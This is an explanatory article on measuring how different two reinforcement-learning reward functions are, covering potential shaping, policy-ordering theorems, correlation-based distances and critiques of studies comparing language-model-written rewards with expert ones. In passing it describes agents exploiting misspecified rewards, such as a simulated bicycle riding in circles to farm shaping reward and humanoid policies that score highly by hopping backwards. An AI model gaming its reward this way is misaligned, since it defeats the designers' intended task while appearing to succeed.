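# Measuring how different two reward functions are

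## When do two reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving numbers that score what it did. A reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Engineers write some reward functions by hand, fit others to human demonstrations or preferences, and now have language models write some as code. When a task has two reward functions, it is natural to ask how different they are.

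The obvious way to compare two reward functions is to train an agent on each and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. They object that training takes a lot of computation, that a run may fail because of the training algorithm rather than the reward, and that a successful run is evidence only about the environment it took place in. In their example, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best and C least, but the learned reward puts C above B. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C.

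Comparing the rules themselves avoids the training run, but it requires a decision about which differences between two rules matter.

### States, policies and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. A transition is a single move from s to s′ by action a, and its reward is R(s, a, s′). The environment is everything in the process except R.

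A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows it traces out a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return is the average of G over the randomness in the start, the actions and the dynamics. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return, and the top-ranked policies are optimal. Regret is the true return an agent loses by following a policy chosen under some other reward.

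An environment with two states, x and y, is enough to illustrate most of this. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, and the discount is 0.9. The reward R is 1 for arriving at y, including from y itself, and 0 for arriving at x, so its values on the transitions xx, xy, yx, yy are (0, 1, 0, 1). Starting from x, the best policy is to go to y and stay, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that alternates between the states collects 1 on every other step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so its regret is about 4.74. An agent that never leaves x gets no reward and has a regret of 10.

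### Why subtraction fails

A reward function can be treated as a list of numbers, and the difference between two reward functions can be measured as the straight-line (L2) distance between their lists. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be large for reward functions that order policies identically and small for ones that order them oppositely. In the example, R is (0, 1, 0, 1) and 100R is (0, 100, 0, 100). They are about 140 apart, yet multiplying every return by 100 cannot change which of two policies has the larger return. The reward functions 0.01R and −0.01R are only about 0.028 apart, but their policy orderings are exact opposites. Under −0.01R, the best plan is to go to x and stay there.

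Dividing out the scale would fix this case but not the next one, because two reward functions can differ by more than scale and still rank policies in the same order.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra reward to guide an agent towards a goal, but this can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of that name by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives the example of a bicycle. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, so a forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1. Each trip forward and back earns a net 1, so the agent can collect more reward by repeating it forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who saw this happen in a real experiment in 1998. Their agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not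 punished for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The cure is to take the 3 back whenever the bicycle retreats. In general form, choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Along a trajectory of T steps the added terms sum to

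[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels. If the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) also goes to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent does not choose its starting state. The expected return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, and the policy ordering does not change. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the work done along a path depends only on its two ends. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as credit assigned to a state, which every policy starting there then loses from its total. It also proves the converse,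 that a change of reward is potential shaping if, for each state, it shifts all returns from that state by the same amount.

In the two-state example, take Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −2. The move xx gains 0.9·0 − 0 = 0, xy gains 0.9·(−2) − 0 = −1.8, yx gains 0 + 2 = 2, and yy gains −1.8 + 2 = 0.2. The shaped reward R′ is (0, −0.8, 2, 1.2). It looks like a different task because the immediate reward at x is now higher for staying than for moving to y, and at y it is higher for leaving than for staying. Yet the four policies that make a fixed choice in each state have the following returns.

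| Policy | From x, under R | From x, under R′ | From y, under R | From y, under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to y and stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Shuttle between x and y | 5.26 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 6.74 |
| Stay in the starting state | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Go to x and stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Returns from x do not change, because Φ(x) is 0, and returns from y all rise by 2. Checking one step at a time confirms this. At x, moving to y gives a return of −0.8 + 0.9·12 = 10, while waiting one step first gives 0 + 0.9·10 = 9. At y, staying gives 1.2 + 0.9·12 = 12, while leaving for one step gives 2 + 0.9·10 = 11. Going to y and staying is still optimal, and a wrong move in either state lowers the return by exactly 1, as it did under R.

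That last fact holds generally, and Klassen's slides derive it from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. All actions available in a state therefore lose the same amount of value, and near-optimal policies stay exactly as near to optimal as before.

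The discount in the shaping term must match the agent's discount. If the four numbers of R′ stay the same but the agent's γ is lowered to 0.3, the best policy is to go to x and stay there, which is the opposite of the optimal policy under R at any positive discount.

A constant shift, which adds the same c to every reward, is shaping with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task that never ends, it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return and changes nothing else. In a task that ends, shaping leaves an extra term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the return, which depends on where and when the episode stops, and the policy influences that. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore restrict the potential of terminal states to zero. A constant shift breaks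 this restriction and can change the best behaviour. For example, if a maze gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finds the exit, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent does best by delaying its exit.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They also proved a converse. As Gleave and colleagues restate it, for any added term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some dynamics for which the old and new rewards share no optimal policy. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975 and calls the 1999 converse partial because its proof assumes complete dynamics, meaning that no transition is ruled out in advance. Jenner and colleagues later weakened that assumption. Their proof allows some transitions to be known to be impossible, provided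 that whenever a state has two possible successors, the agent could have different actions leading to each.

### S′-redistribution

The remaining harmless change redistributes reward among the possible next states of an action. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and a second gives 0 in the likely case and 5 in the unlikely one. Both average 1, and expected return depends only on these averages, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Skalse and colleagues named this S′-redistribution, which covers any change to R that preserves its expected value over the next state S′ for each state and action. Impossible transitions have probability zero, so their rewards can take any value.

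This freedom depends on the dynamics staying the same. If the odds in the example shift to even, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 2.5. A theorem in the paper on invariance generalises this. Given any reward and two sets of dynamics, S′-redistribution under the first set can produce a reward with any chosen expected values under the second, for every state and action where the two sets differ. In the example, this means solving two linear equations, one per set of odds, for two unknown payments. A reward learned in a simulator could therefore match the true one perfectly there and be arbitrarily wrong on a real robot whose movements follow slightly different odds.

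### The policy-ordering theorem

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a complete condition for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, in any order.

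The "if" half follows from the arguments above. For the "only if" half, Skalse and colleagues give a geometric picture in *STARC*. Each transition has a count of how often a policy passes through it, with a visit at time t counting as γ^t. Going from x to y and staying there gives a count of 1 for xy and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for yy. The expected return is the sum of each count times its reward, which here is 1·1 + 9·1 = 10 under R and 1·(−0.8) + 9·1.2 = 10 under R′. Expected return is therefore a linear function of the counts.

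The counts cannot vary freely, because an agent has to enter a state before it can leave it. For |S| states and |A| actions, the counts of all policies fill a solid region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Two linear functions rank the points of this region the same way only if they increase in the same direction within it. They can still differ in steepness, which corresponds to positive scaling, and by a constant across the region, which corresponds to shaping and S′-redistribution.

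In the two-state example, a reward function has 2·2·2 = 8 entries. Four of them belong to impossible transitions, such as choosing y and landing in x, and have no effect. The two values of Φ account for two of the remaining four degrees of freedom. That leaves two numbers, and scaling removes their common size, so a single angle determines the entire policy ordering.

### Three kinds of sameness

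Two rewards can share their optimal policies in one environment and agree on little else. For example, we can alter R by raising the reward for staying at x from 0 to 0.6 and leaving the other three transitions unchanged. Going to y and staying is still optimal, with a return of 10, but never leaving x now returns 6, which is more than the 5.26 from shuttling. If someone later makes it impossible to stay at y, the best policy under R is to shuttle, while the best policy under the altered reward is to stay at x. Skalse and colleagues describe the full class of changes that preserve optimal policies in their paper on invariance. The class is very wide, because each state can be assigned any value, as long as the rewards make the originally optimal actions attain that value exactly and every other action fall short by any margin.

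A stricter condition is that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in one environment, and the theorem of Skalse and Abate describes exactly when this holds. This condition is more useful in practice than having the same optimal policies, because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal, and two reward functions with the same optimal policies may rank that policy differently.

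Neither condition guarantees that two rewards will still agree if the dynamics change. For that, they must share their optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Positive scaling and potential shaping guarantee this, but S′-redistribution does not. A theorem in an appendix to *STARC* implies that some pairs of rewards order policies the same way under any dynamics without being related by scaling and shaping. The 1999 converse does not rule this out, because it concerns a term that must be safe to add to every possible reward, which is a stronger requirement than agreement between two particular rewards.

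Which condition to require depends on how the reward will be used. The first is enough for an agent that solves one fixed task to optimality, but if people will transfer the reward from a simulator to a machine, only the last is safe.

### From sameness to distance

These criteria only classify two rewards as the same or not the same, and real pairs are almost never the same. To measure how much they differ, we need a distance d. This is usually required to be a pseudometric, which means that d(R, R) = 0, d is never negative, d(R₁, R₂) = d(R₂, R₁), and d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃) (the triangle inequality). A metric must also give a positive distance to any two rewards that are not identical. Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a blog post that summarises the paper of the same name, explains that this would be a mistake here because R and 100R are not identical but should have distance zero.

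Gleave and colleagues point out a practical use of the triangle inequality. If querying the true reward takes a lot of time or money, one can build a stand-in once, within a distance ε of the true reward. Any candidate's distance to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus ε.

The most common ingredient of these distances is the Pearson correlation ρ. Take the values of two rewards over the same collection of transitions. The correlation is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when one reward is a rising straight-line function of the other, −1 when it is a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Gleave and colleagues convert it to the Pearson distance:

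D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Pearson distance needs its square root to satisfy the triangle inequality. Reward functions A and B can correlate at 0.71, and B and C at 0.71, while A and C do not correlate at all. If the distance were 1 − ρ, the distances from A to B and from B to C would each be 0.29, but the distance from A to C would be 1, which violates the inequality. The corresponding Pearson distances are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.71, which satisfy it.

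A correlation of 0.9 gives a Pearson distance of 0.22, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The scale is uneven, so a drop in correlation from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.22 to the distance, while a drop from 0 to −0.5 adds only 0.16. Two rewards at a distance of 0.2 may therefore have a correlation that most people would call excellent, and a distance of 0.7 means no linear relation, not 70 per cent disagreement.

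Positive scaling and constant shifts leave the Pearson distance unchanged, but potential shaping can change it. In the two-state example, the step rewards of R and R′ correlate negatively, although the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

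## How have machine-found rewards been compared with expert-written ones?

Expert rewards are written by human researchers for a particular task, usually with hand-made shaping to help training. To test whether a machine can write a better one, most researchers use the rollout method and score the trained agents on the task. A few also compare the two rewards directly. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) did both. It reported that rewards written by a language model trained better policies than expert rewards on most of its tasks, and that most of the model's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones.

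### Reward search before language models

To judge which of two rewards is better, researchers need a score that doesn't depend on either. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed one. The agent learns from the reward, and a separate fitness function scores the trained policy on the task itself. For a robot that lifts cubes, the fitness might be the share of attempts that succeed. The best reward is the one that leads the learning algorithm to the policy with the highest fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

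*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automated reward search and describes one such search. Each candidate reward assigned a value to every combination of a few features, such as the agent's hunger and thirst. Researchers trained an agent on each candidate and picked the reward whose agent accumulated the most fitness over its lifetime.

The number of candidates grows too fast for this to work on larger problems, so later researchers turned to evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates and varies them. Niekum, Barto and Spector used it in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010). Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2019) applied it to robot navigation, and Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) used it to tune predefined reward components on a large scale. Ma and colleagues describe all three as tuning parameters inside a template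 a person had supplied. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* instead describes the 2010 work as a search over symbolic programs that was flexible but needed many evaluations.

### How Eureka writes and selects rewards

Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, needs no template. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the variables for the robot and the objects around it. GPT-4 does not receive the expert reward. It writes a reward function as a Python program and names each term so that Eureka can track it.

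In each iteration, GPT-4 independently writes 16 reward functions as programs. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains one policy on each program that runs without errors, and the fitness function scores the policies. The system keeps the reward function whose policy scores best and summarizes its training run in text, listing the value of every reward term and the fitness at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues call this summary "reward reflection". GPT-4 then uses the winning program and its summary to write 16 new versions.

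Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, each lasting five iterations, which produced up to 400 candidate rewards. Two iterations of 16 attempts gave better results than 32 first attempts, so the iterations matter as well as the number of attempts. When the summary contained only the fitness values, without the separate terms, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

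### How Eureka scored against the experts

The test covered 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine came from the Isaac Gym simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 came from a benchmark called Dexterity and require two robot hands to do things like open a bottle or pass an object. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the expert rewards.

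On the Dexterity tasks the fitness function records success or failure. On the Isaac tasks it varies, so Ma and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

score = (fitness with the new reward − fitness with the sparse reward) / |fitness with the expert reward − fitness with the sparse reward|

The sparse reward is the fitness function itself, which the agent can also train on directly. A score of 0 means the new reward did no better than the sparse reward. A score of 1 means it matched the expert's reward, if the expert's reward beats the sparse one.

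Eureka reports outperforming the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties. It corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks, the same number on which Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the expert reward (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks).

Ma and colleagues clipped each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had extreme values. For example, one Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Fitness on that task is a success indicator between 0 and 1, so a score this high is possible only if the expert reward's result was within about 0.08 of the sparse reward's. The score therefore reflects how little the expert reward achieved as much as how well the new one did. Clipping keeps such a task from dominating the average, but it also hides how far a reward falls below the sparse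 one.

Some of the other scoring choices favor the expert rewards, and some favor Eureka. Ma and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned to make the expert rewards work well, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka benefits from having picked its rewards by the same fitness function that later graded them, and from main results that take the best of five searches. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, which guards against a single lucky run. They scored each of these runs by the best of 10 checkpoints, for Eureka and expert rewards alike. This may help Eureka a little, since its training curves on Dexterity were less smooth than the expert ones, and taking the highest point helps an erratic curve more.

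The expert rewards were also not the best a person could write. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. In another experiment, Eureka started from the expert reward instead of from scratch. On a task where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. On every task in this experiment, the revised reward did better than both the expert reward and the one Eureka found from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

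### The correlation test

Two programs can look different and compute nearly the same thing, so Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had only rewritten the expert rewards in different code. They used the nine Isaac tasks, many of which are common in reinforcement-learning research, so GPT-4's training data might have included similar rewards.

Ma and colleagues took all the transitions from a policy's training run on a Eureka reward, from the agent's first random movements to its last practised ones. They computed the Eureka reward and the expert reward for each transition, then took the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values.

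This correlation uses step rewards, not episode returns, and it does not remove potential shaping, which alone made the correlation negative in the two-state example. The transitions also come only from agents learning from the Eureka reward.

Ma and colleagues plotted each Eureka reward's correlation with the expert reward against its normalised score. Most of the Eureka rewards correlated weakly with the expert reward and outperformed it. The average correlation per task tended to fall as the tasks became harder and involved more variables. In a few cases the correlation was negative and the Eureka reward did much better than the expert's.

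The Eureka paper concludes that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design that may run counter to human intuition. It attributes the greater difference between Eureka's rewards and expert rewards on harder tasks to the expert rewards being further from optimal, which leaves more room for something different and better. The trend fits that explanation, but it would also appear if rewards for complicated tasks had more terms for two designers to choose differently. The test also leaves out the 20 Dexterity tasks, which include all five on which Eureka fell short of the expert.

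### Two rewards with negative correlations

Ma and colleagues printed the code of two negatively correlated rewards, so it is possible to check what the new principles might be.

The first reward is for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. It has a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward and a normalised score of 1.45. It compares the object's orientation with the target using a number q between −1 and 1. Because of how the simulator represents rotations, both 1 and −1 mean a perfect match, and 0 means that the object is half a turn away. The reward's rotation term is exp(−0.5·m), where m is the smaller of q and 1 − q. This term is about 1.65 when q is −1, and 1 when q is either 0 or 1.

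| q | What it means | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect match | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn away | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn away | 1.00 |
| −1 | Perfect match | 1.65 |

A perfect match can take two forms. The term gives the highest reward for one form, but gives the other the same reward as the worst orientation. A comment in the code lists the range of m as 0 to 1, which is wrong when q is negative. The term for keeping the fingertips near the object also rewards the wrong behavior, because a fingertip beyond the distance limit gets the highest possible value. A separate fixed penalty partly offsets this.

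An agent can still learn the task from this reward, since the rotation term is largest when the orientation is correct. But at least some of its difference from the expert reward looks like a coding mistake rather than a new design principle. In another reward for the same task, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the formula makes the penalty largest just above the speed limit and almost zero well above it. The mistake survived because the score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the search selects rewards by score.

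The second printed reward is for opening a cabinet, with a correlation of −0.30 and the score of 11.98. It has one term for bringing the gripper to the handle, one for closing the fingers around it, and one equal to exp(20·d), where d is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms never exceed 1, while the third rises from 1 when the drawer is shut to about 2,440 at d = 0.39, where the fitness function begins to count success. Making progress on the actual goal outweigh everything else is a recognisable design choice, but it also means that any transitions with the drawer far open would dominate a correlation of step rewards.

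### Later comparisons by task score

Many later studies compare machine-written rewards with expert ones only through the policies those rewards produce. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which works without a human-provided fitness function. Language models read a description of the task, write their own metrics as code, and vote on which candidate reward did best. Cardenoso and Caarls then graded the final rewards with metrics they had defined themselves.

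They ran LEARN-Opt and a released version of Eureka ten times each on five tasks and compared the results with the simulator's original rewards. The table gives average scores over four random seeds that the searches had not used. Lower scores are better in the first two rows, and higher scores in the rest.

| Task and metric | Original reward | Eureka, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
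|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The best run of each system beats the original reward on four tasks out of five, but the average run loses on all five. Picking the best of ten runs by the same score that the table reports makes those runs look somewhat better than they are, and several of their leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. These results do not refute the original Eureka study, because Cardenoso and Caarls used a small model, gpt-4.1-nano, and eight candidates per iteration instead of 16. The results still suggest that claims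 about machine-written rewards should specify whether they concern a typical reward or the best one from a long search.

Which reward does better also depends on the type of task. *PCGRLLM* (2025) compares human and language-model rewards for agents that generate game levels. The human rewards did better in the two scenarios that combined several conditional goals, and the language model's did better in the two that mostly involved spatial constraints. The paper's explanation is that human designers are better at balancing competing goals.

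In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared machine-found rewards with an unusually strong expert reward, the one used to train GT Sophy, a racing agent that outperforms top human players. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers had refined that reward over time. The automated system used a model that can interpret video, rather than a fitness function, to compare pairs of trained agents and choose the better one. A person gave feedback on the winner of each round. They report agents competitive with GT Sophy on the one track and car they tested.

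The search also measures agreement between a reward and a set of preferences, rather than between two rewards. Before training on a new reward, the system checks how often it ranks pairs of recorded driving segments the same way the video model did earlier. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a reward that agrees with 75 out of 100 choices gets 0.5. The system discards the lowest-scoring rewards, which saves training time.

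All these comparisons are reliable only if the benchmark score measures performance well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated how fully each one completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on a set of simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much. There were only two raters, but the hand-written policies show, independently of the ratings, that a robot can score highly without walking or crawling as a person would.

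In the Eureka study, Ma, Liang and colleagues had a person guide the search for a humanoid running reward by describing in words what looked wrong. The resulting agent ran somewhat slower than the one with the best fitness, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### Later comparisons of the rewards themselves

In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a search based on Eureka to find rewards for a robot hand that turns an object while holding it in the air, and they report the correlations of these rewards with the expert reward. The expert reward uses 66 variables and 111 lines of code, while the best reward from each of the five language models they tried uses 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines.

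The correlations of these five rewards with the expert reward range from 0.30 to 0.47. In simulation, the policies trained on them completed 5.26 to 5.48 rotations per episode, compared with 4.92 for the policy trained on the expert reward. But their episodes also ended sooner, after about 23 to 24 seconds instead of 27. An episode can end early when the agent strays too far from what the task allows. The fitness function counted successful rotation steps, so it gave little advantage to rewards that produced a steadier grip. On a real hand, the three policies that Field and colleagues tested achieved more rotations on average than the expert's (1.18 to 1.37, compared with 0.99) and also lasted longer, though sometimes only slightly.

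Field and colleagues interpret the low correlation, together with the shorter episodes, as a sign that the language model had less contextual information than the human designer. In the Eureka study, Ma, Liang and colleagues took the same kind of result as evidence of novelty. Either interpretation could be correct, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

Two other works use EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore potential shaping. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses it to support the observation that extra rounds of search bring less and less improvement because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums of terms and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

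*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC to compare hand-engineered rewards with rewards learned from demonstrations rather than written as code. On four robot-arm tasks, the distances between the two range from 0.47 to 0.54. Since EPIC is a Pearson distance computed after removing shaping, these distances correspond to correlations of about 0.56 to 0.42. One of the older methods has distances of 0.70 to 0.71 on the same tasks, which means almost no correlation. The paper treats the hand-engineered reward as the ground truth, so a larger distance counts as a larger error. The Eureka study instead treats the expert reward as a competitor, and counts a reward that differs from it and scores higher as a discovery.

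## What does a correlation of step rewards or episode returns measure?

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to correlate their step rewards, as Ma and colleagues did for Eureka. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one reward that a linear function of the other accounts for. Field and colleagues' correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with the expert reward therefore correspond to 9% to 22% of the variation.

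If two rewards have a correlation of exactly 1 across all transitions, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so the two rank all policies in the same order in a task that never ends. Other values are much harder to interpret, even when they are very close to 1.

### Step rewards in the two-state example

In the two-state example, R is (0, 1, 0, 1) on the transitions xx, xy, yx and yy, and its shaped version R′ is (0, −0.8, 2, 1.2). Suppose all four transitions have equal weight. R averages 0.5 and R′ averages 0.6, so the deviations from the averages are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−0.6, −1.4, 1.4, 0.6). Multiplying these pairwise and adding gives −0.8. The squared deviations sum to 1 for R and 4.64 for R′, so

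ρ = −0.8 / √(1 × 4.64) = −0.37

The Pearson distance is 0.83, which is further apart than two unrelated rewards would be. Yet R and R′ agree about every policy.

Shaping can also produce the opposite error, a high correlation between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. R and −R rank policies this way, and their correlation is −1. Adding the same shaping to both, with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10, leaves both rankings unchanged. The shaping terms are (0, 9, −10, −1), so R becomes (0, 10, −10, 0) and −R becomes (0, 8, −10, −2). The correlation is now 180/√(200 × 164), or 0.99.

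The squared deviations of R sum to 1 before shaping and 200 after it. Nearly all the variation in the two shaped rewards comes from the shaping they share, so the correlation mostly compares the shaping with itself. A larger potential would bring the correlation closer to 1. If we instead add the shaping to one copy of R and subtract it from another, the two copies correlate at −0.99 even though they rank all policies the same way.

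Expert rewards usually contain hand-made shaping, which can change the correlation between two rewards without changing which policies either one favours. If two rewards for a task both include a large term for getting closer to the goal, that term can raise their correlation. If only one of them includes it, the correlation can fall.

### Episode returns

Correlating returns instead of step rewards seems natural, since an agent tries to maximise its return. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) plotted the returns of whole episodes under one reward against their returns under another, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did the same for segments of a fixed length. Gleave and colleagues later turned these plots into a distance called Episode Return Correlation (ERC), which is the Pearson distance between the returns of sampled episodes under the two rewards.

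ERC handles shaping better than a correlation of step rewards does. Over an episode of T steps, shaping changes the return only through the potentials at the two ends:

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every episode starts in the same state, ends in the same state and has the same length, the extra terms add up to the same number in every episode. The Pearson correlation ignores a constant shift, so ERC doesn't change. The length matters if γ is below 1 and the final potential isn't zero, although Gleave and colleagues mention only the start and end states. In a discounted task that never ends, only the start has to be fixed.

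This is also why step rewards are so vulnerable to shaping. A step reward is the return of a one-step segment, and these segments start and end in different states, so the shaping terms vary between segments. Longer segments have the same problem if they start at different points in an episode.

In the two-state example, each of the four fixed policies has the same return from x under R and R′, so the correlation is 1, as it should be.

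If episodes can start at either x or y, shaping can change the correlation. We compare returns over eight episodes, one for each policy from each start. Adding shaping with Φ(x) = 0 lowers every return from y by Φ(y) and doesn't change the returns from x. When we add the same shaping to R and −R, the correlation of their returns rises from −1 to 0.15 with Φ(y) = 10, and to 0.99 with Φ(y) = 100. When we shape one copy of R with Φ(y) = 100 and another with Φ(y) = −100, their returns correlate at −0.99. Changing the potentials gradually produces every value in between.

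Gleave and colleagues make this argument for any two rewards, but the potentials in their paper need correcting. They first give two start states the same potential c, which has no effect if all episodes start in one of those two states, so the start states need different potentials. The two rewards also need opposite potentials to push the correlation towards −1. Their conclusion still holds. In one of their simulated tasks, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 because of the random starts.

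ERC is also sensitive to S′-redistribution, because the return of a single episode depends partly on chance. Suppose each episode consists of one fair coin toss that the agent can't influence. One reward function gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the other does the reverse. Every policy has an expected return of 0.5 under both, but the returns of individual episodes have a correlation of −1. Averaging the returns of many episodes from the same policy would remove this effect.

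### Which episodes, and how large the rewards

A return correlation also depends on which episodes are in the sample. For example, starting from x, going to y and staying there returns 10 under both R and the altered version that gives 0.6 for staying at x. Shuttling between x and y returns 5.26 under both, and never leaving x returns 0 under R and 6 under the altered version. The correlation over these three episodes is 0.77. It is exactly 1 over any sample in which the agent never stays at x, because the two rewards give the same amounts in those episodes. It is −1 if the sample contains only shuttling and never leaving x.

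Gleave and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simulated maze, where they measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one. With episodes from a randomly moving agent, the ERC distance was 22 times as large for one learned reward as for the other, but with episodes from an expert agent the ratio was about 1.5.

A few very large rewards can also determine the whole correlation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses a simulated task in which an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The task has two alternative true rewards. One mainly penalises dangerous blood sugar levels, and the other puts more weight on the cost of treatment. Both give −10¹³ if the patient dies.

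Under the first reward's formula, all the terms except the death penalty add up to a penalty of at most about 10 million over an episode, which lasts up to 5,760 steps. The death penalty is a million times larger. If the patient dies in some of the sampled episodes and survives in others, the two sets of returns correlate at almost exactly 1, however differently the rewards score the treatment of survivors. Reversing the sign of every term except the death penalty in one of the rewards would not visibly change the correlation. If the patient survives in every sampled episode, the correlation compares only the treatment terms.

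### Ranking trajectories instead

One way to limit the influence of large values is to compare the order of the returns and ignore their sizes. Kendall's rank correlation does this by counting the pairs of items that appear in the same order in two rankings and the pairs that appear in opposite orders.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use it to measure how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward function orders the same pairs by return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is

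TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

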